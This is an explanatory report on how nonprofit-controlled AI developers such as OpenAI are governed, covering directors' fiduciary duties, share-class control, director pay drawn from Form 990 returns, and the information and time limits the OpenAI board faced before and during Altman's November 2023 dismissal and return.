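# Volunteer and unpaid boards of nonprofit-controlled AI developers

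## What is a nonprofit-controlled AI developer, and what must its directors do?

A nonprofit-controlled AI developer is a company that builds and sells artificial intelligence and in which a charity has the right to choose the directors. The main example is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which began in 2015 as a charity, OpenAI, Inc. The charity opened a for-profit business in 2019 and took the name OpenAI Foundation in 2025. It still controls the business, now OpenAI Group PBC. At the end of 2025, the charity held about $167 billion in equity and share rights in that company (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

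A small board governs the charity. Most of its members are outside directors, who neither work for the organisation nor manage it. Most of OpenAI's outside directors served unpaid until 2023, and OpenAI has paid most of them since 2024. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a related arrangement in which a trust elects most of the board, but no charity controls the company.

### A charity has no owners

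In an ordinary company, stockholders oversee the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which explains the company's own governance, says that stockholders elect directors and may remove or sue them, and that companies often pay directors in shares so that they gain when stockholders gain. In start-ups, the two groups are tied even more closely. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms that invest in a young company usually insist on board seats, which let them influence who runs the company, what it spends and whether it is sold.

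A charity has no stockholders, and in many charities the sitting directors choose their own successors. A charity's defining rule, which the legal scholar Henry Hansmann analysed in "The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise" (1980), is that it may not distribute profits to the people who control it. It may earn a surplus, even a very large one, and pay reasonable salaries and fees, but it must keep the surplus or spend it on its purpose.

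Hansmann's explanation for why anyone would want such an organisation is called contract failure, and *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* still describes it as the leading economic theory of the subject. A donor who pays for food aid in a distant country cannot see whether the food arrives, so a supplier with owners could deliver less and keep the difference. Managers who cannot keep the difference have less reason to cheat, so the ban on distributing profits partly substitutes for inspection. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's original form makes sense because the public cannot easily check whether a laboratory is putting safety ahead of revenue.

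The ban removes one temptation, but it doesn't provide anyone to check the work. *Agents Without Principals*, a law review article on the economics of nonprofits, argues that without shareholders demanding profits, an organisation can become inefficient or spend money on activities that its supporters would refuse to fund if they could see them. It adds that the waste may exceed what owners would have taken in profit. Hwang and Lund (2025) dispute the idea that only accountability to shareholders keeps managers disciplined. The nonprofit enterprises in their study show long economic success, which is good evidence against the view that a business without owners must be badly run. This is less reassuring about OpenAI, where the main worry is that the business will run very well but abandon its purpose.

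Some outside checks remain. Donors can stop giving, and staff can leave. State attorneys general can act for the public, a role that the Ohio Attorney General traces back centuries in the common law. But none of them is present when managers make decisions, so most of the oversight falls to the board.

### What the directors owe

The directors who govern a charity may leave daily tasks to its officers and employees, according to the Minnesota Attorney General, but they must stay active, informed and engaged. They have fiduciary duties, which are the legal duties of someone who holds power on behalf of others.

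The duty of care concerns effort and attention. A director must act with the care that an ordinary prudent person would use in a similar position, but directors "need not always be right" (Oregon Department of Justice, 2017). *A Guide to Minnesota's Charities Laws* gives the example of a director who hears a report that an employee is stealing and must look into it. The standard is fairly forgiving, so a director who studied a warning about an AI system and misjudged it is less likely to have breached the duty than one who ignored the warning.

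Loyalty means putting the charity's interests ahead of one's own. *Good Faith, Due Care, and Loyalty*, an article by the law firm Ward and Smith, gives the example of a director who rents a hotel penthouse for the annual meeting and charges it to the nonprofit. OpenAI's 2019 rules addressed a much larger conflict of interest. They allowed some directors to hold a financial stake in the business, but only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including payouts to investors.

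Directors of a charity must also keep to its purpose. If donors built a charity to run a children's hospital, its board cannot simply decide to spend the endowment on an opera house. Lawyers often call this the duty of obedience, though they define it differently. The Oregon and Minnesota guidance refers to obedience to the law, while ACC Docket, a publication for company lawyers, includes the organisation's mission and governing documents. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the directors of OpenAI's charity to act to further its mission, as well as with loyalty and care.

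That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. It is far less specific than a mission such as running a children's hospital. A board could argue that releasing a powerful model early would benefit humanity, or that holding the same model back would. Such a broad mission leaves much to the directors' judgement and makes a clear breach hard to prove.

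### How a charity can control a company

The simplest way for a charity to control a business is to own all of it. If the business is a limited liability company, the charity can be its only member, which is the legal term for an owner. The charity then normally picks the managers and has the only claim on the profits.

Outside investors complicate nonprofit control because they want a share of the profits and often a say in how the company is run. The company can respond by creating a special class of shares that carries the right to elect directors. The holder of those shares can then choose the board even if it owns only a quarter of the company, or almost none of it. The strength of that control depends on the shares' terms, particularly who else can remove a director and who can change the terms.

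The special shares can also be held in a trust, whose trustees must follow binding instructions. Most trusts exist for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust serves a stated aim instead, so it is less clear who can enforce it. The company itself and groups of stockholders that have held enough stock for long enough can enforce Anthropic's trust, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the arrangement.

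OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company that has stockholders and may pay them dividends, though people sometimes take the label to mean something close to a charity. Its directors must balance three things, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists as the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. A charity's directors have no stockholders' interests to weigh. Anthropic acknowledges that the PBC form permits directors to consider the public interest without making them directly accountable to anyone but stockholders. Both companies therefore added further governance arrangements.

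### OpenAI in 2019 and in 2025

OpenAI (2019) announced its first for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, a limited partnership with around 100 employees. The charity controlled the business as general partner, while investors and employees shared in the returns as limited partners. Their returns were capped, at 100 times the original investment for first-round investors, and anything above the cap belonged to the charity. Three of the charity's eight directors at the time, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, were employees of the business they oversaw.

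In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said that the charity would stay in control while the business became a PBC. The change took effect that October and removed the cap on returns. Investors and the charity now hold ordinary stock. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the shares at closing as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees and other investors. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

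The Foundation holds about a quarter of the equity, too little to control the company through ordinary votes. It relies instead on Class N stock, a special class that lets its board appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors. Accounts differ on whether others can remove directors too. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that Delaware's attorney general described a sole power both to appoint and to remove. Not For Private Gain's *November update* reads the right to remove as non-exclusive, and the California memorandum fits that reading, since it attaches the word "sole" only to appointments. If someone else can also remove directors, the directors have a reason to keep that party content.

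The two boards also have nearly the same members, so the Foundation's directors are largely overseeing themselves. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews safety decisions and can halt a model's release. A second director was to leave the company's board within a year. The others owe their duty to the mission when they act for the Foundation, but on most matters they must balance the mission against stockholders' interests when they act for the company.

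### Anthropic as a comparison

No charity controls Anthropic. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a purpose trust, holds the company's Class T stock, which has no economic rights but elects a majority of the directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), four of the seven board seats belonged to the trust in October 2026, and one of those four was vacant. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, describes the trustees as independent of management and investors.

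The trust's reach is narrower than the Foundation's, which appoints OpenAI Group's entire board. Anthropic's October 2026 filing gave its founders, through another special class of shares, 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Public investors hold shares too: as Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports, the company sold stock to the public that November. And the directors whom the trust elects are still directors of a PBC, with stockholders' interests to weigh, as the trustees themselves must. Anthropic is useful here because its trustees face much the same task as OpenAI's outside directors, watching a large commercial laboratory from a part-time seat without owning it. (The share labels invite confusion. Class N carries control at OpenAI, whereas at Anthropic it is ordinary stock stripped of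 its vote.)

### Six conditions for oversight

Whoever has the right to appoint directors chooses who may make decisions. To oversee an AI company, those directors also need information, time, expertise, independence, a motive to scrutinize it, and power they can use. The same six requirements apply to every board and trust discussed below.

The board needs information about what the company is doing, including what managers would rather not report. For an AI developer, that covers safety test results, incidents and release plans. Under the Oregon guidance, senior managers should open a charity's books and records to the board. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California entitles Kolter to everything the company's directors regularly receive.

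Directors also need time to read papers, attend meetings and ask follow-up questions. That time is scarce because the people such boards recruit tend to have demanding jobs already. For example, the chair of Anthropic's trust, Neil Buddy Shah, is also chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation.

Expertise is the ability to understand the material or to find someone who does. A board can recruit experts, as OpenAI's nonprofit board did in September 2026 when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined to serve on its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained that he joined in response to the risk of losing control of AI. A board can also hire advisers, and under the Oregon guidance a charity's board may do so at the charity's expense. OpenAI Group must lend the Foundation staff and other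 resources without charge where the Foundation reasonably needs them. This helps, but advice about a company from its own employees has limits.

Directors are independent if they have no ties, such as a salary, a stake or a close business relationship, that would give them something to lose by disagreeing with management. The California memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent in this sense, but lets that same board decide who qualifies. Independence can also conflict with expertise, because many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for the companies that build it or have invested in them.

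A motive to look is anything that makes a director ask an awkward question when silence would be easier. A charity's director usually has no money at risk, as a stockholder does, so the motive must come from conscience, concern for reputation, fear of a lawsuit or, possibly, a fee.

A board can hold a legal power without being able to use it effectively. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. According to Fan and Nguyen, nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and by 22 November Altman was chief executive again. A narrower power, such as the right to hold back a single model, may be easier to use because it does not force the staff to choose between the board and the chief executive.

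## Are the directors and trustees in fact unpaid?

Until the end of 2023, most of OpenAI's outside directors were unpaid. In 2024 all eight outside directors received fees, and six received more than $125,000. It is less clear what Anthropic's trustees receive.

The OpenAI figures come from Form 990, the annual tax return that US charities must make public. A charity must list every director on it, with an estimate of their weekly hours. It reports its own payments to directors separately from those made by related organisations, such as a company it controls, so anyone who checks only the charity's payments can mistake a well-paid director for a volunteer. The information also arrives late. Sam Altman signed OpenAI's form for 2024 on 17 November 2025, more than ten months after the year had ended.

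### Pay from 2016 to 2024

The table draws on ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page in the news organisation's database of charity tax returns. It leaves out directors who also worked for OpenAI, such as Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It also leaves out Altman, who was an unpaid director in 2016 and 2017 and later ran OpenAI.

| Year | Outside directors who received nothing | Outside directors who received pay | Who paid |
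|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | Musk, Karnofsky, Yoon, D'Angelo, McCauley, Hoffman (not all in every year) | None | – |
| 2020 | Hoffman, Karnofsky, D'Angelo, McCauley | Zilis $200,000 | The charity |
| 2021 | Hoffman, Karnofsky, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | Zilis $100,000; Hurd $67,433 | Related organisations |
| 2022 | Hoffman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | Zilis $75,000; Hurd $75,000 | Related organisations |
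| 2023 | Hoffman, Zilis, Hurd, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner, Taylor, Summers | None | – |
| 2024 | None | Summers $143,702; Taylor, D'Angelo and Desmond-Hellmann $140,000 each; Seligman and Simo $127,500 each; Nakasone $99,030; Kolter $53,494 | Related organisations |

Outside directors appear 39 times in the eight returns from 2016 to 2023, and 34 of those entries show no pay from any source. Some of the unpaid directors were wealthy, such as Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Others came from research or philanthropy, such as Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University policy centre, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

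Three outside directors took part in dismissing Altman in November 2023: Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. None of them had ever received a fee. The fourth director behind the decision, Sutskever, was OpenAI's chief scientist, and a related organisation paid him $300,000 that year. The outside directors of November 2023 were therefore volunteers. The board that replaced them was unpaid only for its first few weeks. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers joined on 29 November 2023 and received nothing for the rest of that year.

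### Zilis and Hurd

Before 2024, the only outside directors who received money were Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas.

The largest payment, $200,000 to Zilis in 2020, is the only one that came from the charity itself. OpenAI's 2020 return classes it as base compensation, not a bonus, and lists Zilis as working ten hours a week, compared with three for each of the four unpaid outside directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also each worked ten hours a week for the charity, on top of 30 at the business. OpenAI did not explain the payment in the return's pay schedules or accompanying notes.

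Under the tax form's rules, a director can receive reasonable pay for board service and still count as independent, but not if they are an employee or earn more than $10,000 as a contractor for other work. In 2020 OpenAI counted only four of its eight voting directors as independent. Three of the others were Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, so one outside director must also have failed the test, most likely Zilis. OpenAI also reported four volunteers that year, the same as the number of unpaid outside directors. Together, the ten hours and the independence count suggest that Zilis was doing some work beyond attending board meetings. This is only an inference, because OpenAI did not name the four independent directors, and a director can fail the test for other reasons, such as a relative's dealings with the organisation.

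The purpose of the 2021 and 2022 payments is unclear too. Zilis and Hurd each received exactly $75,000 in 2022, which looks more like a set fee than payment for separate pieces of work. But if it was a fee for board service, it is odd that four other directors received nothing. OpenAI may have offered a fee to every director and most declined it, but there is no direct evidence for this.

The payments had stopped by 2023. OpenAI's 2023 return shows that Zilis stayed on the board until 25 February and Hurd until 31 May, and it lists no pay for either of them.

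### The change in 2024

OpenAI's related organisations paid the eight outside directors a total of $971,226 in 2024. That is nearly twice the $517,433 that all outside directors had received in the previous eight years combined. D'Angelo, who had appeared in six successive returns with no pay, received $140,000.

Some of the differences in directors' pay reflect when they joined. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August 2024, so his $53,494 covers less than five months. At that rate he would receive about $134,000 for a full year, close to what most of the others received. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June. The return does not include a fee schedule, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining variation comes from committee work or other duties.

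These are substantial sums for part-time work. OpenAI estimated that each outside director worked five hours a week, and at that rate $140,000 would come to about $540 an hour. Six of the eight also received more than the chief executive's reported pay. The related organisations paid Altman $65,638 in 2024, plus an estimated $48,036 in other compensation.

OpenAI reported that it paid nobody on the list an amount that depended on the revenue or net earnings of the charity or its related organisations. This matters because a director whose income grew with revenue would have a direct reason to favour an early product release.

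Equity is harder to rule out. In both 2023 and 2024, three people on the list held profits interests in a related organisation. A profits interest is a right to share in a business's future growth, so it is worth nothing when granted. These interests generally depended on the holder staying in service. OpenAI did not name the three people. They may well have been current or former staff, since Brockman, Sutskever and the charity's treasurer, Chris Clark, appear on both lists. But D'Angelo, Taylor and Summers also appear on both, so the returns alone do not rule out that an outside director held such an interest.

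### When the company pays its overseers

All of the 2024 fees came from related organisations, although OpenAI recorded all of the directors' hours as work for the charity. In effect, the business paid the directors of the charity that controls it. The return lists a dozen related companies, including OpenAI Global LLC and several foreign subsidiaries, but it doesn't show which of them paid the fees.

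The business may have paid the directors' fees simply because it had far more money than the charity. In 2024 the charity's income was $691,271, less than the fees, and it spent only about $165,000 apart from grants. It could have paid the directors from its savings, but the fees would have used up about 7% of its net assets. Since the charity controlled the business, charging the fees to the business may have seemed a matter of bookkeeping.

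The arrangement still creates a conflict of interest, because a director of OpenAI's charity has to put the mission first, even when that harms the company. Such a director may have to vote for something that costs the business a great deal of money while receiving an income from that business. Ordinary companies also pay the directors who supervise their managers, but this is accepted because those directors are supposed to serve the company and its stockholders.

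Kolter is the clearest example of the problem. The charity set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and by the end of that year a related company was paying Kolter, the committee's chair.

The conflict is more serious if the payer can punish a director. The payer had no legal power to remove one. OpenAI stated that the charity's members, who elect the board, are its sitting directors. Investors therefore had no vote, and Altman was the only manager with one, because he was a director. A director could still lose the fee by resigning under pressure, as some did after the attempt to dismiss Altman. A fee of $140,000 a year is unlikely to influence a major decision by someone with a large fortune, but it could matter more to an academic or a public servant, whom a board might recruit for their independence from the industry.

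Directors listed as "independent" on the tax return may still be paid. In 2024, OpenAI counted eight of its nine directors as independent, all except Altman, and all eight received money from a related company. This is consistent with the form's rules, which disregard reasonable pay for board service. To find out whether a director depends on the company for income, a reader has to look at the pay table.

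The charity could remove much of the difficulty by setting the fees and paying them itself. In 2024 it could fairly say that it lacked the money, but it no longer can. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, the charity gave about $41 million in grants in 2025. An extra $1 million for directors' fees would be a small addition. The charity's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, so the money would still come indirectly from the company, but the company would no longer pay the directors itself.

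### The 2025 return

On 1 December 2026, The New York Times reported on OpenAI's 2025 return. Slashdot's excerpts from the article and EconoTimes's account cover the charity's assets and grants but give no figures for directors' pay, so 2024 remains the latest year for which the fees are clear.

From October 2025, most of the charity's directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board, and a company can reasonably pay people for sitting on its board. If the 2025 figures show such a director's pay as a single sum from a related organisation, it will be hard to tell how much was for work for the company and how much was for work for the charity. Kolter's entry should be easier to interpret, because Kolter sat only on the charity's board. A payment from the company to Kolter would mean that the company was still paying the head of the safety committee.

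It is also unclear whether any outside director has received equity since the restructuring. Ordinary shares would create a stronger conflict of interest than a flat fee, because their value could fall if the board delayed a model's release.

Other documents might settle some of these questions, but OpenAI has become less willing to share them. In its return for 2020, it stated that its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements were available on request. In its returns for 2023 and 2024, it stated that it made no documents available except as the law required. The annual return is therefore the main public source on who pays the people overseeing the company.

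### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's trustees hold no financial stake in the company, such as shares. They could still receive a fee, as an outside director of a charity can, so having no stake does not show that they are unpaid, though people sometimes assume it does.

It is unclear how much the trustees are paid, if anything. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is not a charity, so it does not have to publish a Form 990 with a line for each trustee. As a listed company in the United States, Anthropic must publish what it pays its directors, including those the trust elects, but the trustees are not directors. Without better evidence, it would be wrong to call them volunteers or to assume that they earn what OpenAI's directors do.

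If the trustees receive fees, the money probably comes from Anthropic. The trust's Class T stock pays no dividends, so the trust would need another source of income, such as a donor, to pay the trustees itself. Without one, the trustees would be in much the same position as OpenAI's directors in 2024, with an income from the company they are supposed to oversee.

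## What could OpenAI's board see and do before November 2023?

Before November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control over the business, but its outside directors knew only part of what happened there. They were part-time volunteers with almost no staff, and they relied on the chief executive, Sam Altman, for most of their information. The board dismissed Altman that month, but he returned as chief executive less than a week later.

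Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed Musk's claims in 2026, but several former directors and executives had already testified under oath. None was a neutral witness. Shivon Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats in the November 2023 dispute. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, have since founded their own AI companies. Sutskever still has a financial interest in OpenAI, which makes his criticism of its chief executive somewhat more credible.

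### From nine directors to six

OpenAI began 2023 with nine directors. Altman, Sutskever and the president, Greg Brockman, worked there. The six outside directors were Zilis, Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman and Will Hurd. According to OpenAI's tax return for 2023, Hoffman and Zilis left in February and Hurd at the end of May. Hoffman was investing in other AI companies, and Hurd entered the presidential race a few weeks after leaving.

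The remaining directors filled none of the three seats before November, when The New York Times reported that they could not agree on candidates. The departures had cut two experienced technology investors and a former congressman from the board. Employees now held half the filled seats, so the outside directors no longer had a majority.

The departures left fewer directors for routine oversight, but they also made it possible to dismiss Altman. In his October 2025 testimony, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said that he had considered proposing the dismissal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. With six directors instead of nine, a majority required four votes rather than five. The three outside directors could reach four if an employee on the board, such as Sutskever, voted with them.

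Some of the outside directors had ties that could have affected their judgement. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reported from the trial that Zilis sometimes passed information to Musk after he left the board in 2018. D'Angelo's company, Quora, was a large OpenAI customer, and a statement reproduced by 9to5Mac (2024) defended this as helpful "customer representation". OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. A customer has a reason to stay on good terms with Altman, while a link to a competitor might make a director too quick to act. Neither tie explains the vote very well, since D'Angelo and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman.

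### About 575 hours a year

OpenAI reported three hours of work a week for every outside director in its 2023 return. Multiplying that by the number of weeks each director served gives a rough total for the year.

| Outside director | Served in 2023 | Weeks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Angelo | All year | 52.1 | 156 |
| McCauley | To 29 November | 47.6 | 143 |
| Toner | To 29 November | 47.6 | 143 |
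| Hurd | To 31 May | 21.6 | 65 |
| Zilis | To 25 February | 8.0 | 24 |
| Hoffman | To 6 February | 5.3 | 16 |
| Taylor | From 29 November | 4.7 | 14 |
| Summers | From 29 November | 4.7 | 14 |
| **Total** | | | **575** |

That is a little over a quarter of one full-time job. From June to mid-November, only D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner remained, with nine hours a week between them. By November, OpenAI had about 700 employees, who at 40 hours each would have worked about 28,000 hours a week, or more than 3,000 for every hour of outside oversight.

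The year 2023 was also unusually busy for OpenAI. It released GPT-4 in March, added voice to ChatGPT in September and announced GPT-4 Turbo in early November. Microsoft invested $10 billion in the company. The directors had nine hours a week for all of this, as well as the finances, board meetings and the search for three new directors.

The ratio would look bad for almost any board, because outside directors do not supervise individual employees. A better test is whether OpenAI's directors had time to read the safety evidence on a major release and question the people who produced it. Nine hours a week might have been enough if someone had prepared the material for them.

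These hours are unreliable because they are OpenAI's own estimates, which nobody outside has to check. Three hours looks like a standard entry, since OpenAI used it for Hoffman, who left after five weeks, for Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined in the middle of a crisis, and for the unpaid outside directors in 2020. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner must have worked far more than three hours in some weeks of November. Even if the true total were three times as high, it would still be less than one full-time job.

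The directors also had few informal ways to learn about the company. Sutskever testified that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met, and that he did not think Toner, who lived at least partly in Washington, attended every meeting in person. He rarely dealt with either of them in 2023 before the discussions about Altman. This limited contact gave them less chance of hearing about a problem that managers left off the agenda, though it was not necessarily a lapse, since directors can do their job by video.

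### No staff of its own

The charity reported two employees in 2023 and entered no figure for volunteers. Of the people listed on its return, the charity directly paid only Chris Clark, its secretary and treasurer, and Emmett Shear, who served as interim chief executive for ten days that November and received $3,720. They were probably the two employees. If so, the board had no full-time staff for almost the whole year.

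Clark was the person best placed to help the board check on the company, but worked an estimated 30 hours a week for the company and ten for the charity. OpenAI also enforced its conflict-of-interest policy through the secretary, who reminded directors of the policy once a year and answered their questions.

The charity spent $152,290 on accountants and $7,685 on lawyers. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk on nonprofit governance, charged $1,500 an hour, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). At that rate, the charity's legal spending would have bought about five hours. The directors may have had more legal advice, because OpenAI's business reimbursed the charity for about $536,000 of expenses and could have paid some lawyers directly. But a lawyer paid by the business is a poor choice to advise a board that is considering dismissing the head of that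 business.

The charity had enough money to hire a lawyer and a technical analyst who answered only to the outside directors. Its net assets were $18.6 million at the start of 2023 and $21.1 million at the end.

In its 2023 return and in one from a few years earlier, OpenAI described the charity's legal rights over the business, including terms that put the charity's purposes ahead of profit. Neither description mentions a requirement that managers report to the board.

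### ChatGPT, the startup fund and the safety reviews

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Zilis, also a director at the time, said that the entire board had expressed "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. This is the best supported of the complaints, because it came from both Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman, and Zilis, who sent him a message of support afterwards.

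OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, so managers may not have thought the launch important enough to mention to the board. That would make their silence more innocent, but it would also mean that managers alone decided which launches the board heard about.

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young AI companies, and despite its name, Altman legally owned it. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, although he had presented himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI replied that his ownership was temporary and brought him no financial gain, and it ended the arrangement in 2024.

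Even if Altman made nothing from the fund, the directors needed to know about it, because the board could not apply its 2019 voting rule on conflicts of interest without knowing who held what. McCauley testified that directors worried about undisclosed conflicts of interest, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Zilis described a related case that the directors did know about, a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested.

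The most serious complaints are about safety. Toner said in the same podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, gives two examples. Altman assured directors that safety panels had approved features of GPT-4 when they had not. He also failed to disclose that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review.

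Murati testified under oath about a similar incident, in which Altman told her that the legal department had decided one model did not need review by the deployment safety board, OpenAI's internal panel for reviewing new models before release. She said this statement was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, because Sutskever described the same dispute in a memo to the directors.

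Murati's testimony is direct evidence of what Altman told a senior executive, but it does not show that he told the directors the same thing or that the model was dangerous. Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. Still, if the chief technology officer could not rely on Altman's account of a safety check, part-time directors could hardly have relied on it either.

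Directors would have found the safety checks difficult to assess even with honest reports. Toner compared building AI models to alchemy, and said that the safety panel's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash". A director could have confirmed that a review took place and still had little idea how much it proved about a model's safety.

McCauley told the court that the nonprofit board had a mandate to oversee the business, but its main way of doing so was to rely on information it no longer trusted. Under cross-examination, Altman said he disagreed with the four former colleagues who had testified that he lied to them or misled them, The Mendocino Voice reported. Testimony from four people who worked closely with Altman is hard to dismiss, though their accounts are not fully independent, because Sutskever got much of his evidence from Murati.

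The directors were partly to blame for how little they knew. In the nearly one year between the launch of ChatGPT and Altman's dismissal, they could have required written notice of every major release or asked the safety panel to report to them directly. There is no public sign that they did either.

### A case built on screenshots

In 2023 Sutskever told the three outside directors his concerns about Altman. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever sent the three a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

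Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, as did several of the allegations. She had heard one of them, about Altman's departure from the start-up investor Y Combinator, from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. In the memo he suggested other people the directors might question, but he did not know whether they had done so. He testified that he has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters.

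The directors had reason to limit their interviews, because each one raised the risk that Altman would hear of the plan, and he had influence over the board's membership. After Toner published a paper in October 2023 that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point Sutskever supported her removal. Without Toner, the outside directors would have lacked a vote they needed.

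Still, a board with its own lawyer could have checked the memo's main claims against documents before acting. The directors instead relied heavily on one employee's file, compiled largely from another employee's messages. They may have been right about Altman, but they had collected little evidence that would persuade anyone who doubted them.

### The dismissal and return of Altman

On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. According to Fortune (2023), Brockman quit in protest. Murati became interim chief executive and then moved to rehire Altman. Two days later the board replaced her with Shear. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal and joined a staff petition to bring Altman back.

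The directors' legal position remained strong throughout. With Altman and Brockman off the board, four directors remained, and the three outsiders had a majority even after Sutskever changed sides. They gave way because nearly all the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft.

Money probably strengthened that threat. Investors were preparing to buy shares from employees in a deal that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and a collapse would have cost many employees a great deal. The effect of money can't be separated from that of loyalty to Altman or anger at a decision that nobody had properly explained. Sutskever said he had not worried about his own equity.

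Microsoft made the threat believable because it could offer the staff jobs and computing power. Zilis recalled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying that his company was "below them, above them, around them". She took this as a claim to complete control. Legally, that claim was exaggerated, but Microsoft could influence the outcome without a board seat.

At a meeting that week, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalls Toner answering that it would be consistent. A charity's director can say this, though a director of an ordinary company hardly could, because a charity's mission comes before the survival of its business. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think they applied that week.

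Toner's position also had a practical problem, because destroying OpenAI might not have stopped the work that worried the directors. If the staff moved to Microsoft, they would take their knowledge with them, and work on powerful AI would continue at a company that no charity controlled.

After removing Altman, OpenAI's directors briefly considered a merger with Anthropic as a way to keep OpenAI going while the staff were preparing to leave. Sutskever remembers a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and says the other directors were much more open to the idea than he was. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

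The old board won some concessions in the settlement. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but D'Angelo stayed, and Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their seats back. The departing directors also insisted on an outside investigation, according to *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an interview with one of the New Yorker's reporters. The old board had clearly lost the main argument, but given these concessions, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* went too far in describing the resulting board as "entirely subordinate to Altman".

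### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers, who had joined the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI's *Review completed*. OpenAI announced the results on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

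The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust. Taylor said the board had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the instability that followed, as quoted in OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). He added that the decision was not based on concerns about product safety or security, or OpenAI's finances. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

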